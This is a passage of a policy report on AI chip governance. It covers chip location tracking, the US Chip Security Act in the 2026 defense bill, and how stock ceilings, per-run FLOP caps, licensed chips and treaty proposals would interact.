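The real limit is usually nearer 1,000 kilometers, because light travels more slowly in fiber-optic cable and the chip takes time to sign its reply. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, couldn't answer a Singapore server in time. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another device near the server could then answer in its place.

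The chip industry's public and private statements conflict on whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster then told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November, that Nvidia's private reaction when technical safeguards came up was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview.

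This is one lawmaker's account of his conversations. Foster said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia didn't answer the magazine's request to confirm his account. But it fits with other evidence. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. The magazine also cited a September report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, which found that pings were the most cost-effective option. "Untested" may still be a fair description of tracking millions of chips whose owners might cheat. Foster's account concerned location requirements, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia considers a secure off switch feasible.

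Nvidia already has some of the necessary software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their chips across data centers, and it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. According to Bot Mutiny, when MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether it could prevent smuggling, Nvidia didn't answer directly and called the known diversion of its products "a drop in the bucket".

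Nvidia then changed its position quickly. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the US whose main business is renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits, as Faisal reports. Three days later Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

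In August 2025 Nvidia distinguished "optional software features, controlled by the user" from hardware backdoors. The software is now required for these customers, though it still monitors chips and doesn't disable them. It should help find chips that go missing from a company that cooperates, but a smuggler who already has the chips can leave the software off.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

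The Senate's original Chip Security Act was stronger than the version that reached the defense negotiations. The table compares the original with the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defense bill in June 2026.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip before export | A way to verify whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted |
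| Permitted methods | Any feasible technique for verifying location | On-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, pings, or another approved method |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory for export-license holders | The final rule "may include" them |
| Checking what chips compute | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
| Changing how illicitly acquired chips work | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
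| Stronger mechanisms later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |

Neither version of the bill mandates disablement. The 2025 bill would, in effect, have ordered a study of it, and Commerce would have had to require any method it judged appropriate. The 2026 amendment drops that study and adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require features that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places). It also doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks.

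That wording is weaker than a ban. It prevents anyone from reading the amendment as an order to install kill switches, but Commerce could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, and a future administration might argue that those powers let it demand a lock as a condition of export. Chipmakers would contest that, and they could cite the same clause as evidence of Congress's intent.

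The amendment covers AI chips designed or marketed for data centers, and only when someone exports them or transfers them abroad. Chips in the United States are exempt, so the law couldn't be used to limit American training runs. Chips that reached a foreign data center before the rules took effect also seem to be exempt unless they later change hands.

Some provisions address the industry's worries about sales. Commerce would have to compare American chips with foreign competitors every year. It could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness and harmed national security, and if it had no other adequate way to deal with foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a detailed analysis.

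The bill may allow more surveillance than its critics expected. Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which is close to what the Semiconductor Industry Association feared in 2024. The bill may also prevent less smuggling than its supporters hoped, because Commerce could accept periodic audits instead of pings. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that owners who expect an inspection can move the evidence first, and that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

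Rehman, who was writing about the text that a House committee approved in March 2026, also criticizes its slow timetable. The June amendment keeps the same main deadlines. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by the end of 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. The March text was firmer in places, requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and making reports of failed checks compulsory.

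### The defense bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act isn't law. The House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), and supporters then tried to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By October the full House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

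On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. As of 4 December, negotiators were expected to release the combined text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so this one looks likely to pass, but its final wording on kill switches could differ from Huizenga's.

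Two other measures are in the same package:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, and give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner countries would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

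As Faisal describes them, these measures control who may buy or use chips and the machines that make them, but don't put a lock on any chip. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected to all three when lawmakers moved to add them to the defense bill in July.

A July 2026 bill concerns shutting down AI models rather than disabling chips. A developer can shut down a model and run a different one on the same chips minutes later. Disabling the chips would stop every model on them, but a copy of a dangerous model could keep running elsewhere.

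No jurisdiction appears to require AI chips to stop working without a renewable license, or to cap how many chips an owner may link together. The US came closest to such a cap with its 2023 request for comments, which did not require anyone to build anything.

According to Bot Mutiny, Representative Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check that the license is valid before a chip can connect. This would be much closer to the designs of Petrie and CNAS than anything in the defense bill. Foster's description leaves open whether the license would expire, who would issue it, and whether a chip that had already connected would ever have to stop.

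## What would such chips add to a ceiling on the total stock of chips?

Governments could enforce a stock ceiling without locking any chips. Aarne and Petrie think good tracking of the chip supply chain would be enough to cap total data-center compute. Locked chips would add some control over how a country uses the chips it keeps under the ceiling.

### One very large run or 31 smaller ones

Suppose a treaty allows a country one million reference chips. In 90 days, they can do:

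**1,000,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 3.1×10²⁷ FLOP**

The country could put all of that into a single run, if its network could connect the chips, or it could do 31 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. A per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would block the single large run but still permit the 31 smaller ones, and the country could double the number of smaller runs by buying another million chips.

| Limits in force | Largest run in 90 days | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
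|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of one million chips | 3.1×10²⁷ FLOP | 31 |
| Per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | as many as the country has chips for |
| Both | 10²⁶ FLOP | 31 |

A negotiator's best argument for the lock is probably that it would let a country keep far more chips. Without a per-run cap, a treaty would have to lower the country's ceiling to about 32,000 chips to hold 90-day runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. With a per-run cap that worked, the country could keep 31 times as many and use them for hospitals, search engines and ordinary research.

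The ceiling covers risks that the per-run cap misses. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state with more chips could run more AI systems that search for better algorithms, then use the results to build better AI researchers. This could happen without any run above the cap. A limit on total compute would slow the process, though algorithms would still improve.

A ceiling also limits the damage if the locks fail, because a country with a tenth as many chips to unlock would need ten times as long to complete the same training run.

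### How many unlocked chips would defeat the cap?

A country that keeps some chips without a lock can ignore the per-run cap on those chips. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, it needs:

**10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 90) ≈ 32,000 chips**

That is 3.2% of the million, so locking 96% of the country's chips would not be enough.

The world's total stock is far larger. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a count by the research group Epoch AI of more than 60 very large sites, which together equal about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, though the estimate is rough, partly because some of the sites are still under construction. The total is more than double the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but their figure probably comes from an earlier count.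 The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Size of the run | Unlocked chips needed to finish it in 90 days | Share of a one-million-chip ceiling | Share of 44 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 3.2% | 0.07% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.3% | 0.007% |
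| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.03% | 0.0007% |

A stricter cap therefore requires a more complete register of chips. An authority that lost track of 10,000 chips could still enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP fairly well, but it could barely enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Where the unlocked chips would come from

All chips in use today would count as unlocked. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most unlocked chips are therefore in countries that would have to lead any agreement, which makes the chips easier to register but also means those countries have the most chips they could hide.

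Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The table supports this, since a run needs 32,000 chips whether the world has one million or 100 million.

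**Undeclared and smuggled chips.** Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is about 31 times as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. Smuggled chips alone may be enough for such a run. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

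These chips would still need power and cooling. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that examines satellite images found every data center above that size but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. An owner with 32,000 chips could split them among four sites of 8,000 and train with little communication between the sites, though less efficiently. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who also disguised the buildings could hide as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, though they think this would be difficult.

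Licenses have a clear advantage over a stock ceiling alone when chips disappear later. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government moves chips to a secret data center and reports them lost. If it were normal to lose 1% of chips a year, a government with a million chips could divert 32,000 in a little over three years without reporting an unusual loss. A licensed chip would become useless in the secret data center once its allowance ran out, whereas an unlicensed chip would keep working.

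**Production outside the agreement.** Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because the factory would be too large and complex. To prevent production outside the agreement, they would rely on a few choke points in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

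A country that stayed out of the agreement could build its factories openly. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If it met that target, and each chip was about 80% as fast as the reference chip, a year's output would equal 480,000 reference chips, or 15 times the number needed.

China is still well behind in total capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier 2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend-based site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For a cap, though, the relevant threshold is 32,000 chips, which Huawei's site would pass if Colossus 2 equaled at least 460,000 H100s. The sites in Liang's count average a little under 200,000, and the largest is presumably several times bigger, so one Chinese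 data center with no foreign lock could probably do the run by itself. A per-run cap at this level would therefore need China's agreement, and locks on Chinese chips too.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer gaming GPUs. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice if a state or large company bought them in bulk, and they think recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. Their suggested fix, if the cards became a problem, is to make most new ones more like game consoles, which don't easily run arbitrary software.

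The exemption is reasonable if the cap is high, but a treaty with a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would soon have to cover gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090 peaks at about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a fifth of the reference chip's peak. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 160,000 of them at the same utilization, and gaming cards are harder to combine efficiently. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,600 cards would be enough, close to the number Pluralis has already used in one run over the internet, though at lower efficiency.

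### How long would it take to replace the stock?

CNAS and FlexHEG's designers made separate estimates. Both start when chipmakers begin serious work, which none is known to have done.

| Estimate | Designing the hardware | Replacing older chips | Total | Finished, if work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | mid-2032 to the start of 2035 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | autumn 2030 to late 2034 |

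Petrie and Aarne based the replacement time on the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power. If every new chip had a lock and the total kept growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, unlocked chips would make up 30% of the world's capacity after one year and under 3% after three. Growth may already be slower. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales of computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, the unlocked share after three years would be about 6%.

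These estimates apply to the frontier of AI development, where old chips become useless because rivals have so many new ones. Under a fixed cap, old chips stay useful because they don't have to keep up with new ones. An H100 will do as many operations a day in 2034 as it does now, and 32,000 of them will still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if their owner keeps them running.

A stock ceiling would also make the replacement of unlocked chips slower than estimated, because the estimates depend on rapid growth. Once a country reaches its ceiling, it can add a locked chip only by retiring an old one. If chips last five years and the country replaces a fifth of them each year, the unlocked share takes about 4.8 years to fall below 3.2%. The parties could speed this up by requiring owners to scrap old chips early, but somebody would have to pay for recently bought hardware that still works.

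Some shortcuts avoid replacing the chips:

- **Firmware.** Petrie's best case for license firmware was twelve months, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses the same figure but rates the firmware's resistance to tampering as low.
- **Retrofits.** Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on the makers' sales records, followed by a recall of some of them to add FlexHEG parts. Petrie and Aarne note that the trays in Nvidia's 72-chip racks have slots for storage drives, and that a guarantee processor might fit in an unused one. The scale is daunting. At 10,000 chips a day, retrofitting 44 million would take 12 years, though a million would take only 100 days.
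- **Monitored buildings.** Inspectors could watch old chips without altering them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient if every chip is in a monitored facility, because inspectors who couldn't verify what the chips were doing could have the power cut off.

Gathering old chips into monitored buildings is the most practical of these options, but it makes the lock less important, because governments that can do this could put the new chips there too. The lock would then mainly reduce the need for inspections and limit what chips could do if someone removed them from the building.

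### Which limits are closest to ready?

Ansari did not rate a stock ceiling as a single mechanism, but the April 2026 taxonomy covers most of what each limit would need:

| Limit | What it needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ceiling | Physical inspections, export controls, monitoring of chip factories | currently deployable |
| Stock ceiling | A register of chips, full control of production | near-term |
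| Cluster cap | Limits on a data center's network equipment | near-term |
| Cluster cap | Limits built into the chip | speculative |
| Per-run cap | FLOP counters on the chip, or FlexHEG's records | requires R&D |
| Operating license | Enforcement by the chip's hardware | requires R&D |
| Joint approval of runs | Several governments' signatures before a run can start | speculative |

"Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings aren't test results, but they are a fair guide to what exists.

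The stock ceiling does much better, because inspectors can count chips with methods governments already use for other goods. Its main difficulty is political, because a ceiling near today's stock would end the growth of an industry that doubles its capacity in well under a year. Ansari's ratings for inspections and factory monitoring don't account for this difficulty.

Waiting for better locks also carries a risk. Ansari argues that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may end before the locks are ready. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, very strict export controls can end it sooner by pushing the excluded country to develop its own chips faster.

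### How treaty proposals combine the limits

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines its FLOP budgets and cluster limits with a ceiling on chip production. National authorities would license production under quotas set by an international agreement, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs. They could raise or lower the quotas as risks and demand changed. The proposal gives 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling for a run, but Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed it as the proposal's strict limit.

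Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². People could keep using existing models, but further training of those models could use at most 10²³ FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover runs well below today's frontier. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the draft also includes caps on chip production.

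The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the run limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unmonitored group could not easily break it. But 20 such groups working together could reach it in 90 days, and they would cost about $10 million at the draft's price of about $500,000 per group. This arrangement would be illegal because the draft counts chips that work together as one group even if they are in different places, but enforcing that rule would still require detecting the arrangement.

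Koopmanschap and Barten also list the thresholds in two less restrictive proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Banned above | License or monitoring above | Limit on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | not specified | not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
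| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* equals the combined peak speed of 10,000 reference chips. A single cluster of that size would need 7.9 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the limit on total FLOP would matter mainly when several clusters shared a run. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would let one cluster reach the same total in 289 days.

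All of these treaties could take effect before licensed chips are available. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access, then add tamper-resistant mechanisms to the chips to reduce the number of inspections needed. They acknowledge that a country could break the treaty quickly if the chips still exist. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

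Aarne and Petrie set no thresholds because they think the right numbers depend on the technology and the treaty's goals. They also give a serious argument against using locks in a treaty between rivals. If one state secretly learns to defeat the locks, the other state's chips stay locked after the treaty collapses, which lengthens the cheating state's lead. Under a treaty that relied only on verification, the other state could respond at once. They conclude that such a treaty would probably be more stable, unless a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking it.

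They support this with a simple model in which each side values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the side that breaks the treaty first has a 75% chance of winning. They find that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the treaty. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, the value of breaking it is:

**0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9 ≈ 1.01**

Staying in the treaty is worth 1, so the choice between staying and breaking it is almost even, and a small change in the chance of winning would decide it. A low stock ceiling could help because it slows whoever breaks the treaty first, even if the locks turn out to be worthless.

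### Using licenses as the ceiling

The issuing authority could apply a stock ceiling through the licenses. Every 90 days, it would issue a country licenses for a total of 3.1×10²⁷ FLOP, the output of a million reference chips over that period. If the country bought another million, the same total would have to cover twice as many chips. The authority could raise or lower the total in the next period without anyone having to build or scrap chips.

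Petrie's firmware licenses count clock cycles, so the authority would have to grant fewer cycles to chips that do more in each one.

A license quota is weaker than a physical ceiling. If a country had two million chips and a quota sized for one million, it could use its whole 90-day quota in 45 days, unless the authority issued it in small installments. If the country broke the locks, it would have two million working chips instead of one million. Owners would have little reason to buy chips they couldn't license, but a government planning to leave the treaty might buy them to break the locks later. The quota also doesn't cover unlocked chips, so the authority would have to count those separately and subtract their output from the country's total.

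### Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.1×10²⁵ in two years and 4×10²³ in five. The number of unlocked chips needed to train it in 90 days would fall from 32,000 to about 130 over those five years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold by itself, which equals nearly two years of progress on that trend.

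*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the cap, using broad tests of models' abilities and lowering it when a model matches an earlier one's results with less compute. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the executive council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction in the cap. While they disagreed, the existing cap would become less restrictive every month as models needed less compute to reach the same results.

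Aarne and Petrie doubt that a treaty has to keep lowering its limits. Better algorithms also help those with the most chips, who could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore focus on governing whichever models are most advanced at the time. Their argument is plausible for dangers such as hacking, where defenders can use the same tools. It is much less reassuring if some level of ability is dangerous regardless of what anyone else has, as Scher and colleagues fear. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise the cap would eventually have to cover home computers.

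Regulators who only want reports, by contrast, face pressure to raise their thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

A treaty could avoid some of the delay by making the reduction automatic. The cap would fall by about 9% a month, to match a threefold yearly gain, unless the parties voted to hold it. Each new license could set the cap for that month, so even a chip without a reliable clock would follow the schedule, as long as its owner hadn't stored up old licenses.
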